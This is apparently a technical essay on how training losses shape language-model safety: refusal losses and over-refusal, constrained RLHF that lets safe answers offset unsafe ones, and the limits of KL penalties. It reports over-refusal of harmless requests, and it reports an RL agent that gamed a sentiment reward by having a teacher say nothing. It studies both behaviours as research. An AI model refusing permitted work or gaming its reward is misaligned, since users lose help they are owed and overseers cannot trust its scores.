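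Chen and colleagues observed this when they measured the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model at several points in a DPO run, using GPT-4 as the judge. Early on, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling at that stage, so overfitting in the usual sense can't explain the decline. The researchers suspect that widening the gap further had begun to damage the model's general ability to write.

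Optimizing the win rate directly would remove the mismatch, and RLHF comes close to doing so. But Zhang and Ranganath found that such methods did worse in practice than they should in theory, because they are hard to optimize. They advise DPO users to save copies of the model during training and keep the one with the best win rate, not the lowest loss.

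## What does a hinge-style refusal loss teach a model to refuse?

A chatbot should refuse a request when the expected harm of answering outweighs the expected benefit. Developers can't calculate either quantity for every request, so they label a set of prompts as harmful or harmless and train on the labels. A hinge-style refusal loss pushes the model's refusal score up to at least +1 for prompts labeled harmful and down to at most −1 for prompts labeled harmless. This teaches the model whether to refuse a kind of prompt, but not how much the expected harm and benefit of answering differ. Most of the over-refusal researchers have measured comes from models trained with a different surrogate, the imitation of stock refusals, and much of it depends on which prompts developers included in the training set.

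### Borderline and flagrant requests get the same score

Suppose that a share p of raters call a certain kind of prompt harmful, and let s be the model's refusal score for it. The average hinge loss is

p·max(0, 1 − s) + (1 − p)·max(0, 1 + s).

Between s = −1 and s = +1, the expected hinge loss is 1 + (1 − 2p)·s, which slopes downward whenever p is above one half. The minimum is therefore at s = +1 for every such p, so the best score is the same at 51 percent as at 99 percent. The expected logistic loss is lowest at s = log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.04 for 51 percent and 4.60 for 99 percent.

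With the dividing line at zero, both losses lead to the same decisions, so a hinge doesn't cause over-refusal by itself, at least if the model can give each kind of prompt its own score. The lost information matters when developers use the score for something else, such as giving partial answers to borderline requests.

It also matters if they change their minds about how cautious the model should be. So far, both mistakes have counted equally. Suppose instead that a missed harm costs ten times as much as a needless refusal, and take p as the probability that a prompt is harmful. Refusing is then better when 10p > 1 − p, that is, when p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. Developers can build this into either loss by multiplying the loss on harmful labels by 10:

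| Share calling it harmful | Hinge | Logistic | Hinge, harm × 10 | Logistic, harm × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1 | −2.94 | −1 | −0.64 |
| 20% | −1 | −1.39 | +1 | 0.92 |
| 51% | +1 | 0.04 | +1 | 2.34 |
| 99% | +1 | 4.60 | +1 | 6.90 |

For 100 prompts that each have a 20 percent chance of being harmful, the expected penalty is 20 × 10 = 200 for answering them all and 80 for refusing them all. The best rule therefore refuses all 100, including the 80 expected to be harmless. This is a lot of over-refusal, but it results from the 10-to-1 weighting rather than surrogate bias, so objections to it apply to that ratio and not to the loss.

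Suppose the developers trained without the weights and adopted the ten-to-one ratio later. With the logistic loss, they can move the dividing line from 0 to −log 10, or −2.30. The model then refuses the 20 percent kind and still answers the 5 percent kind. With the hinge loss, both kinds score −1, so no dividing line separates them and the developers have to retrain the model.

### Hinges that compare responses

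The hinges that developers have used in practice mostly compare two responses to the same prompt. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, minimized

max(0, δ − log π(y⁺|x) + log π(y⁻|x)) − λ·log π(y_ref|x),

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses, δ is the margin, and y_ref is a response that the model should remain likely to write. They set δ to 1, so the hinge reaches zero once the preferred response is e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely as the rejected one. That would be a weak requirement for refusals. If a refusal and a harmful answer were the only possible responses, the hinge would stop pushing while the model still gave the harmful answer 27 percent of the time. The last term would keep pushing only if y_ref were also a refusal.

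Zhao and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, not on refusals. Human raters compared four summaries of each of 100 posts and chose the SLiC-HF model's 73 percent of the time. When the researchers trained directly on summaries written by other models, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the model's summaries kept getting longer. This didn't happen when they trained on summaries sampled from the model itself, so they suspected that the data, rather than the loss, caused the growth in length.

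OpenAI used a hinge for refusals in 2024, as Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe. An AI grader estimates the probability that each of about 20 statements is true of a response, for example that it expresses an inability to comply or that it criticizes the user. The total reward is an ordinary reward model's score plus a weighted sum of these probabilities. To choose the weights, the researchers generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, ranked them by written rules, and minimized the average of

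max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)),

where R is the total reward. For a harmful request, the rules rank a brief, polite refusal above a judgmental one, and a judgmental refusal above compliance. For a harmless request, they rank a refusal below a helpful answer. The hinge therefore penalizes a reward that favors needless refusals just as directly as one that favors harmful answers.

Members of the team then evaluated models comparable in size to GPT-4 on 353 prompts, without knowing which model had written which response:

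| Training | Unsafe responses | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| With human safety comparisons | 0% | 15.3% |
| With rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% |

The rule-based rewards avoided most of the over-refusal that came with the human comparisons, but they allowed some unsafe responses that the human comparisons had eliminated.

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand. In a smaller model, over-refusal was 6.3 percent with the hinge-fitted weights, 9.7 percent with the hand-set weights, and 12.3 percent with the hand-set weights multiplied by ten. Unsafe responses fell from 5.5 to 3.8 to 1.4 percent across the same three settings. (The paper's appendix appears to have two column headings swapped, so these figures follow its text.) The hand-set weights were round numbers, not a logistic fit, so we can't tell from this comparison whether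 the hinge's shape contributed to these differences.

### Imitating refusals

The more common surrogate is cross-entropy on example refusals. Developers pair harmful prompts with responses such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and train the model to reproduce them by minimizing −log π(y|x), summed over the response's tokens. This loss has no margin and no rejected response. On the harmful prompts alone, a model that refused everything would do very well. Only the harmless prompts in the training data discourage needless refusals, and only if they are enough like the ones users will send.

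Much of the cross-entropy loss on a refusal also comes from its opening. Suppose a model gives the first token of a stock refusal a probability of 0.01 and each of the next ten tokens a probability of 0.95, since the rest of the sentence is easy to guess. The first token contributes 4.61 to the loss, and the other ten together contribute 0.51. Training can remove 90 percent of the loss by making the model more likely to begin with an apology. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) provides some evidence that this matters. It divides safety responses into a refusal statement and a rationale, and finds that the refusal statement contributes significantly to false refusals.

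The loss also doesn't specify which features of a prompt should lead to the apology. Imagine a refusal score that starts at −1 and adds one learned weight if the prompt contains "kill" and another if it contains "person". The training data consist of a harmful prompt about killing a person and a harmless prompt with neither word. The hinge loss is zero for any two nonnegative weights that add up to 2. If all the weight is on "kill", the model will refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. If it is all on "person", the model will explain that but refuse to say when a certain person was born. Both solutions classify the training data correctly, so directly minimizing the number of mistakes wouldn't favor either one. This kind of over-refusal arises because the examples leave the answer open, so it isn't surrogate bias in the strict sense. Adding the process question as a harmless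 example would rule out the first solution.

*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) notes that safety-trained models tend to associate words like "kill" with refusal, and that most refuse more harmless prompts as they become safer. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked this in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* while fine-tuning three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. Refusal rates for harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes rose together, and the models ended up refusing more than 20 percent of the look-alikes. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10 percent early and midway through training, although the model continued to answer such questions.

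Lu and colleagues attribute the spillover to similarity between prompts. Training a model to give a refusal to one prompt makes the same refusal more likely for another, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model's outputs for the two prompts depend on its weights. They measured this similarity for the first token of the response and found that it was high between harmful prompts and look-alikes throughout training, and that ordinary fine-tuning did little to separate them.

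*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tests this more directly. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from harmful training prompts while keeping everything else. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, stripped of its safety training, refused 3.6 percent of these sanitized prompts. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When harmless examples made up 80 percent of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71 percent. Looser paraphrases that dropped some of the original details brought the rate down to 45 percent, as expected if the model had learned to react to those details.

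### How much comes from the loss and how much from the data?

None of these studies compared a hinge loss with another loss on the same model and labels, so the share of over-refusal due to the hinge is unknown. There is better evidence about how the training data affects over-refusal, and those effects can be very large.

OpenAI trained its model on human safety comparisons twice, because the first version refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparison data, where only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among the low-ranked responses. Refusals therefore appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. The safety comparisons caused this over-refusal even though they made up only 1 percent of the reward model's training data. When the researchers added a refusal as a poor response to every harmless prompt and trained again,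 over-refusal fell from 100 percent to about 15 percent, so the data accounted for most of it in this case.

Xue and colleagues changed both the harmless data and the training objective. They used either about 22,000 generic instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca or 248 examples built from the sanitized prompts. The objective was either cross-entropy or reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward and a KL penalty. These are the results for the Llama 3 model:

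| Objective and harmless data | Refused: everyday requests | Refused: school math | Refused: hard look-alikes | Not refused: harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Cross-entropy, generic | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Cross-entropy, matched | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, generic | 6.7% | 0% | 98.5% | 8.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, matched | 4.4% | 0% | 57.1% | 25.3% |

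For the hard look-alikes, the data made a difference of about 41 percentage points under either objective, while the objective made a difference of only 1 or 2. The objective mattered more for everyday requests, where switching from cross-entropy to reinforcement learning on generic data cut refusals by 50 points. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own responses, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss formula. The matched data also made both models less safe.

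The first row after training looks suspicious because the model refused 96 percent of grade-school math problems after training on 22,000 ordinary instructions, while Lu and colleagues used a similar mixture with much milder effects. The training settings may have been unusually harsh, and the study detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". According to the paper's text, the matched data also reduced refusals to below their starting level, but the Llama model trained with cross-entropy refused more often than it did at the start on all five benchmarks.

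Better data may not be enough if the model already treats harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes as nearly the same. Lu and colleagues tried adding 250 look-alikes to the fine-tuning data. They also tried using the same prompts in a separate stage before fine-tuning, which pushed the model's internal representations of harmful and look-alike prompts apart. The fine-tuning loss was the same in both cases. On a benchmark of difficult look-alikes, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 59 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, 59 percent with the added examples, and 85 percent with the separate stage. Its safety score changed little, from 93 to 91 percent, but it did somewhat worse on general knowledge tests.

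Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, come closest to separating the effect of the data from that of the update. They trained three chat models on 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts and 100 harmless look-alikes with helpful answers, so the supervision was correct. They then measured a "refusal preference margin" on other look-alikes:

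m = log π(refusal|x) − log π(helpful answer|x).

Suppose a harmless prompt resembles the harmful ones, and let m be the model's score for refusing it minus its score for answering it. This is the actual gap between the two scores, not the margin that the hinge loss requires. Let g_r and g_h be the gradients of the refusing and answering scores, and let ḡ be the average negative gradient of the loss on the harmful prompts. A small training step of size η on the harmful prompts changes m by about η·(g_r − g_h)·ḡ. If ḡ has a larger dot product with g_r than with g_h, the step makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless prompt relative to answering it, even though that prompt is correctly labeled.

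The researchers found that a sufficient condition for this held for 70 to 84 percent of the look-alikes. To counteract it, they removed from each look-alike's gradient the part that lay in the ten main directions of the harmful prompts' gradients. The data and the cross-entropy loss stayed the same. The average value of m changed as follows:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Changed update |
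|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.187 | −0.086 | −0.141 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.215 | −0.093 | −0.118 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.159 | −0.081 | −0.113 |

The changed update produced 8 to 17 percent of the total decline, and ordinary fine-tuning on correctly labeled examples produced the rest. The mechanism's role is therefore fairly modest, though these shares don't translate directly into refusals. On hard look-alikes, Llama-2-13B answered 20 percent before training, 59 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 70 percent with the changed update. Gemma-7B answered 62, 58 and 66 percent at the same stages, so ordinary fine-tuning made it slightly worse on this benchmark even though its average m fell. The predicted changes in m correlated only moderately with the actual ones (0.24 to 0.37), and Chen and colleagues don't claim that this mechanism is the only cause.

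Replacing the loss altogether can also help. In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to move their internal activations away from a "refusal direction" for harmless prompts and toward it for harmful ones. Llama-2-7B's average compliance with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones was 62 percent before training, 81 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 91 percent after training with the activation loss. Gemma-7B improved less, with corresponding figures of 72, 73 and 77 percent. The two methods used different learning rates and trained different parts of the network, so the loss may not explain all of the difference between them.

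Some of the remaining over-refusal may not be a mistake, and changing the loss can't settle which requests a model should refuse. Dabas and colleagues point out that the benchmarks reflect their designers' differing views of what is safe. For instance, one benchmark treats a request for illicit trading techniques as harmless, while other people would want a model to refuse it.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

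Refusal training teaches a model to decide whether to answer based on the request, which is a problem when the same information can be harmless or dangerous depending on how much detail the answer gives. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused a request for the same information when the wording made a harmful purpose seem more likely.

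OpenAI replaced this approach in GPT-5 with "safe-completions". One reward model gives a response a safety score s between 0 and 1, another gives it a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h·s.

Explaining why the model can't help, or offering a useful alternative, also counts as helpful. For a request that is safe to answer in outline but not in detail, a full answer might have h = 0.9 and s = 0.2, for a reward of 0.18. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 would earn 0.10, and a safe outline with h = 0.6 and s = 1 would earn 0.60. Refusing a harmless request also earns very little, so the reward discourages over-refusal without requiring prompt labels.

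The researchers compared the two approaches using a pair of models with otherwise the same architecture and training recipe. Human reviewers rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent. An automatic grader measured the largest gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts, where explanations and safe alternatives replaced bare refusals, and only small gains on harmless and ambiguous prompts. This suggests that the change did more to improve refusals than to eliminate needless ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward formula, because the safe-completion model also learned from different example responses.

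*ALTSTEER* (2026) reports that other researchers have moved in the same direction, but its own method keeps the distinction between refusing and complying and is meant to make the refusals more constructive.

Multiplying the two scores also introduces a bias, because a higher score on one can make up for a lower score on the other. Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the safety policy, but a response with a minor violation (h = 0.9, s = 0.8) gets a reward of 0.72, while a fully compliant response with h = 0.7 gets 0.70. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on malicious prompts about illicit activities, though the researchers thought its additional failures were probably less severe. A reward that tolerates small violations would be expected to produce this pattern,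 but they didn't test whether the formula caused it.

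## What does an average safety limit allow?

OpenAI's safe-completion reward lets extra helpfulness make up for a small violation within one response. Constrained RLHF limits a model's average harmfulness, so very safe responses to some prompts can make up for unsafe responses to others. The goal is to keep the share of unsafe responses low, but a model can meet the average limit while that share is still high.

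### From every response to the average

The best-known version is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which trains a reward model R(x, y) to score how helpful a response is and a cost model C(x, y) to score how harmful it is. Crowdworkers label a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violations, and they also pick the more harmful response in each pair. The cost model trains on both kinds of judgment with logistic losses, which push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below. The sign of the score therefore classifies a response as harmful or safe, and its size shows how the response compares with others.

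The aim was to maximize average helpfulness while keeping C(x, y) at or below zero for every response the model might write. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to enforce this, so Dai and colleagues replaced it with what they call a surrogate objective:

maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ −d,

where both averages run over prompts and responses, and d can make the limit stricter. They set d to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the next two.

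A multiplier λ enforces the limit. Each response's reward is R − λC, apart from the KL penalty and a rescaling. After each step, log λ changes by αλ(E[C] + d), where α is a learning rate. If average harm is above the limit, λ rises and training penalizes harm more heavily. If it is below, λ falls and training shifts back toward helpfulness.

Over three rounds of this, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful in the researchers' own evaluation fell from 53.08 percent for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45 percent for the final one. The later rounds also used a stricter limit and new prompts that had defeated earlier versions, so the drop can't be attributed to the average limit alone. The formula is still in use. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) calls a limit on every response hard to solve with neural networks and uses the average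 instead, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the average limit as the standard objective.

### How safe answers pay for unsafe ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) named the problem "safety compensation". In its example, a model gives two responses with harm scores of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one response is unsafe. The hinge max(0, C) counts any harm score C below zero as zero. Averaging the hinge values instead gives (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, so the model fails.

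With these scores, the average limit would allow up to two-thirds of responses to be unsafe. Setting d to 3 lowers that maximum to 47 percent. The limit can also reject a much safer model. If 99 responses score −0.1 and one scores +20, the average is about 0.1, which exceeds the limit even though only 1 percent of responses are unsafe.

There is a case for rejecting that model, since one very harmful response may be worse than several mildly harmful ones. The credit for large negative scores is harder to justify. A harmless response that scores −10 does no more to undo harm elsewhere than one that scores −1. The large scores may partly result from the cost model's own surrogate, the logistic loss, which keeps lowering the scores of clearly harmless responses. Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on large scores in the later rounds.

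A model that maximizes helpfulness has a reason to earn this credit. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, with two possible answers to each:

| Prompt | Answer | Helpfulness | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Ordinary | 4 | −4 |
| Easy | Very cautious | 3 | −10 |
| Risky | Refusal | 0 | −2 |
| Risky | Unsafe | 5 | +5 |

The ordinary answer and the refusal are both safe, and their average helpfulness is 2. Replacing the refusal with the unsafe answer raises average helpfulness to 4.5, but it also raises the average harm score to 0.5, just over the limit. If the model also switches to the very cautious answer on the easy prompt, average harm falls to −2.5 and average helpfulness falls only to 4. The average limit therefore favors a model that is needlessly cautious on one prompt and unsafe on the other. A limit of zero on the average of max(0, C) rules out the unsafe answer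 because extra caution can no longer offset its harm, so the ordinary answer and the refusal become the best choice.

The model can do slightly better under the average limit by giving the very cautious answer only one time in six. Average harm is then exactly at the limit of zero, and helpfulness is 4.42. Ending up exactly at the limit is typical, because the best policy trades any spare safety for helpfulness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the version with a KL penalty, the best policy's average harm equals the limit whenever the best multiplier is above zero.

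When λ is fixed, a response's reward doesn't depend on the other responses. But very cautious answers lower the average, which reduces λ, and a smaller λ reduces the penalty for unsafe answers to other prompts.

### Experiments on Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B

Peng and colleagues propose an alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which replaces C in the penalty with max(0, C). Safe responses then receive only their helpfulness reward, while unsafe ones also incur a penalty. The multiplier can rise up to a cap but never fall.

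The researchers chose three sets of training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average harm score started above, near or below zero, and ran each method five times per set. On the set that started below zero, nearly half of the responses were unsafe, but Safe RLHF did not improve safety further. Late in training, about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe under the average limit, compared with only a few under RePO. One would expect this if the multiplier stops penalizing harm once the average is low enough.

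They also compared finished models, including one trained with SACPO, a variant of DPO that handles helpfulness and safety in separate steps. The cost model used in RePO's training graded responses to held-out prompts, and GPT-4o graded responses to prompts from other datasets:

| Model and training | Average harm score | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
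| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, Llama3.2-3B's average harm score was almost 7 points below the limit, yet 23 percent of its responses were unsafe according to the same cost model. RePO reduced that share to 8.5 percent and slightly raised both models' helpfulness scores, which Safe RLHF had lowered.

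GPT-4o also rated RePO's models the safest, which matters because a model can learn to exploit the cost model it trains on. The two graders' results differed for Safe RLHF and SACPO on Alpaca-7B, possibly because the prompts were different.

Compensation may not explain the whole gap. If the models had used up their entire safety margin, their average scores would be close to zero, not −7 or −12. For Llama3.2-3B, the settings kept Safe RLHF's multiplier, λ, at 1 or above, so the penalty still applied after the model had met the limit. Once λ is at that floor, more caution on easy prompts can't reduce the penalty for unsafe answers any further. RePO also had a learning rate 2.5 times as high, and on Alpaca-7B the researchers compared it with a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had trained. These differences could account for part of the result, although Peng and colleagues regard the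 comparison as a test of the hinge alone. The experiment with the three prompt sets is more direct evidence of compensation.

### Averaging before or after the hinge

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a hinge, but they apply it after averaging. Their method, CS-RLHF, subtracts

λ·max(0, E[C] − d)

from average helpfulness, with a fixed λ and d as the highest average cost allowed. For scores of −10 and +5 and a limit of zero, this penalty is max(0, −2.5) = 0, whereas RePO's average of max(0, C) is 2.5. Because the hinge is convex, the hinge of an average can never exceed the average of the hinges. The two are equal only if no scores lie on opposite sides of the limit, which is when no compensation is possible.

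Pandit and colleagues defend limiting the average by arguing that a limit on each response would mean optimizing against the worst possible violation, which they call "brittle". This is a reasonable objection to penalizing the maximum, but RePO averages the violations and never has to find the worst one. The tradeoff is that its capped multiplier, λ, can't guarantee that every response is safe, since an unsafe response still scores higher overall if its extra helpfulness exceeds λ times its harm score.

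CS-RLHF limits how much safe responses can offset unsafe ones because its scores are never negative. Its cost model is a classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels, with outputs between 0 and 1. A response can offset others only by scoring below the limit d, and by at most d. If d were 0.1, at most 10 percent of responses could score 1, and at most 20 percent could score 0.5 or more. Peng and colleagues' two responses, scored −10 and +5, would exceed this limit. The logistic function converts their scores to about 0.00005 and 0.993, which average 0.497.

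If the classifier's outputs were accurate probabilities of harm, their average would be the expected share of unsafe responses, which is the target. Safe RLHF's average is a poor measure of that share because its scores can be negative and have no fixed range, not because they are averaged. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the score's derivative, so it could even use a cost of 0 or 1. Graded scores are still useful when all of a model's responses to a prompt are unsafe to different degrees, because a 0-or-1 cost would be the same for all of them.

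CS-RLHF did better than Safe RLHF in Pandit and colleagues' tests. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, CS-RLHF's own cost model classified 14 of its responses as unsafe, compared with 98 of Safe RLHF's. Human raters compared the two methods on 1,172 prompts and judged CS-RLHF less harmful on 677 and Safe RLHF on 455. CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the hinge.

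### Limits on confidence, distribution and frequency

A model's average harm measured on a sample may be lower than its true average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training under a deliberately pessimistic limit and then testing the model on held-out prompts. The procedure returns the model only if a statistical upper bound on its average harm is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Developers have to set aside data for the test and may end up without a model. The guarantee also depends on users' prompts resembling the test prompts.

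Safe responses can still offset unsafe ones, because the guarantee is about the average. If half of 4,000 test responses scored −10 and half +5, the 90 percent upper bound on the average would be about −2.35. The model would pass a limit of zero even though half of its responses were unsafe.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the trained model's whole distribution of harm scores with the reference model's. Their method, RAD, matches the two models' scores rank by rank, from lowest to highest, leaves out any rank where the trained model is worse, and requires the improvements at the other ranks to add up to a certain amount. Suppose the reference model's scores are −2 and +2 and the trained model's are −12 and +5. The average improvement is (10 + 0)/2 = 5, which ignores the 3-point increase in harm at the top rank. An ordinary average would at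 least subtract it. The paper's guarantee holds in full only if the trained model is no longer worse at any rank, which the researchers say typically happens near the end of training.

In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, RAD with equal weight on all ranks produced 92 percent safe responses, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF. A version that counted only the worst part of the distribution reached 97 percent, but its responses were less helpful than Safe RLHF's.

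Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, come closest to limiting the share itself, although they do so for supervised fine-tuning and not RLHF. They start with a set of safe example responses and let Δ be how much each one's log-probability has fallen during fine-tuning. At most a share α of the examples may have a Δ above a threshold τ. Instead of counting those examples, they require the average of

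max(0, 1 + β(Δ − τ))

to be at most α, where β sets the slope. This hinge is never negative and is above 1 whenever Δ exceeds τ, so its average is at least as large as the share of examples over the threshold. RePO's hinge doesn't have this property. If half of all responses had a harm score of 0.1, the average of max(0, C) would be only 0.05.

The resulting limit can be much stricter than intended. Entesari and Fazlyab set τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05, which reduces the formula to 10·max(0, Δ). With their 5,000 safety examples, just five whose log-probability fell by 5 would use up the allowance, even though the stated limit allows 250 violations. The method consistently outperformed existing defenses in their experiments, which mixed harmful examples into the fine-tuning data of three models. However, the limit still applies to the probability of stored safe responses, which can fall without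 the model writing anything harmful instead.

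## Does a KL penalty keep a model close to human-like behavior?

Entesari and Fazlyab's limit keeps a model close to a stored set of safe responses. The KL penalty in RLHF applies the same idea to everything the reference model might write. Developers add the penalty mainly to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors, but since the reference model learned from human text, they can also hope that staying close to it will keep the policy's behavior recognizably human. This works only partly, because a policy can stay close to the reference model while doing things people almost never do. The penalty also often seems to affect how much training changes the policy more than which behaviors the policy moves toward.

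### Two small distances and a large one

Let H be the distribution of what a person would write in a given situation. Developers would like KL(π ‖ H) to be small, but nobody can compute H. They therefore train a model to predict human text and use it, or a version fine-tuned on example answers, as the reference model π_ref. Then they penalize KL(π ‖ π_ref) instead.

Training a model to predict human text reduces a different quantity, KL(H ‖ π_ref). This divergence is large if the model gives too little probability to something people do, but it grows only slightly if the model gives a little probability to things people never do. If the model puts 1 percent of its probability on such acts but otherwise matches H, KL(H ‖ π_ref) is only −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats.

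Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to a reference model that is close to human behavior and still be far from human behavior itself. In their counterexample, people (H) never perform a certain act, but the reference model (π_ref) and the policy (π) both perform it with the same small probability, say 0.01. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is then 0 and KL(H ‖ π_ref) is about 0.01, but KL(π ‖ H) is infinite. The penalty controls only KL(π ‖ π_ref), even when it is computed exactly.

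By itself, the counterexample shows only that a KL penalty doesn't guarantee that a model stays close to human-like behavior. KL(π ‖ H) is infinite only because people never perform the act. If they performed it once in a billion times, the divergence would be just 0.15 nats. The policy also performs the act no more often than the reference model does. The greater danger is that reinforcement learning will make the act much more common, and the paper's main theorem concerns how small the KL penalty for that can be.

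### What a careful imitator can't rule out

The theorem is about an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. This method starts with every computer program that could predict a person's next action and gives each an initial weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. It then shifts weight toward the programs that predict well and averages their predictions by weight. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists use it as a model of very careful, open-minded prediction.

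Suppose the imitator has observed people for a long time. Any program that has predicted people well so far can be altered to behave as before until a simple event that has never happened occurs, and then to do whatever earns nearly the maximum reward. The two programs have made identical predictions up to now, so past data fit both equally well. The altered program has a lower weight only because it is longer. If it is Δ bits longer, its weight is 2^(−Δ) times the original's.

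Every program in the average can be altered in the same way. Once the event occurs, the imitator therefore assigns at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability to the reward-maximizing behavior, even if the people it learned from would never behave that way. If an agent switches to this behavior, its KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its existence is at most Δ·log 2 nats, or about 0.69 nats per added bit. (The paper's formal statement divides by log 2 instead, which gives a looser bound.) The added code has to specify the event, the reward, a target level of reward and a search procedure. If that takes 100 bits, the total divergence is at most about 69 nats, however long the agent runs.

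More human data barely helps. It leaves fewer simple events that haven't yet occurred, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses points in time as the events, because each one is new when it arrives and some very large numbers have short descriptions. The agent can also imitate people while it waits and save its whole KL allowance for later.

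The researchers compare KL with total variation distance and don't conclude that KL is the wrong measure. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.1 on that distance would let a policy move 10 percent of its probability to the highest-reward response, even if the reference model would never write it. Under a finite KL limit, the policy at least can't produce a response that has zero probability under the reference model.

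The theorem proves that a reward-maximizing policy with a small KL penalty exists, but not that training would find it. Such a policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward leads to bad outcomes, which the researchers assume. Unlike the model in the theorem, real language models don't average over all possible programs, so it takes an experiment to find out whether they also avoid giving simple behavior a very low probability.

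### A teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which only continued text. It was an open model close to the state of the art at the time. A reinforcement learning agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference model, so the agent's task was to make the student sound happy while writing roughly as Mixtral would.

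The researchers first tried an ordinary per-token KL penalty but couldn't find a strength that worked. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, it could ignore the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept it from learning anything. They then designed the agent's network so that the total KL for an episode stayed within a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats, which they raised gradually from zero over the first half of training.

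With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored the empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. Empty exchanges use few tokens, so the teacher could collect many of these rewards in one episode. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, the teacher could not change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used almost its entire budget to make silence more likely and had moderate success.

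GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
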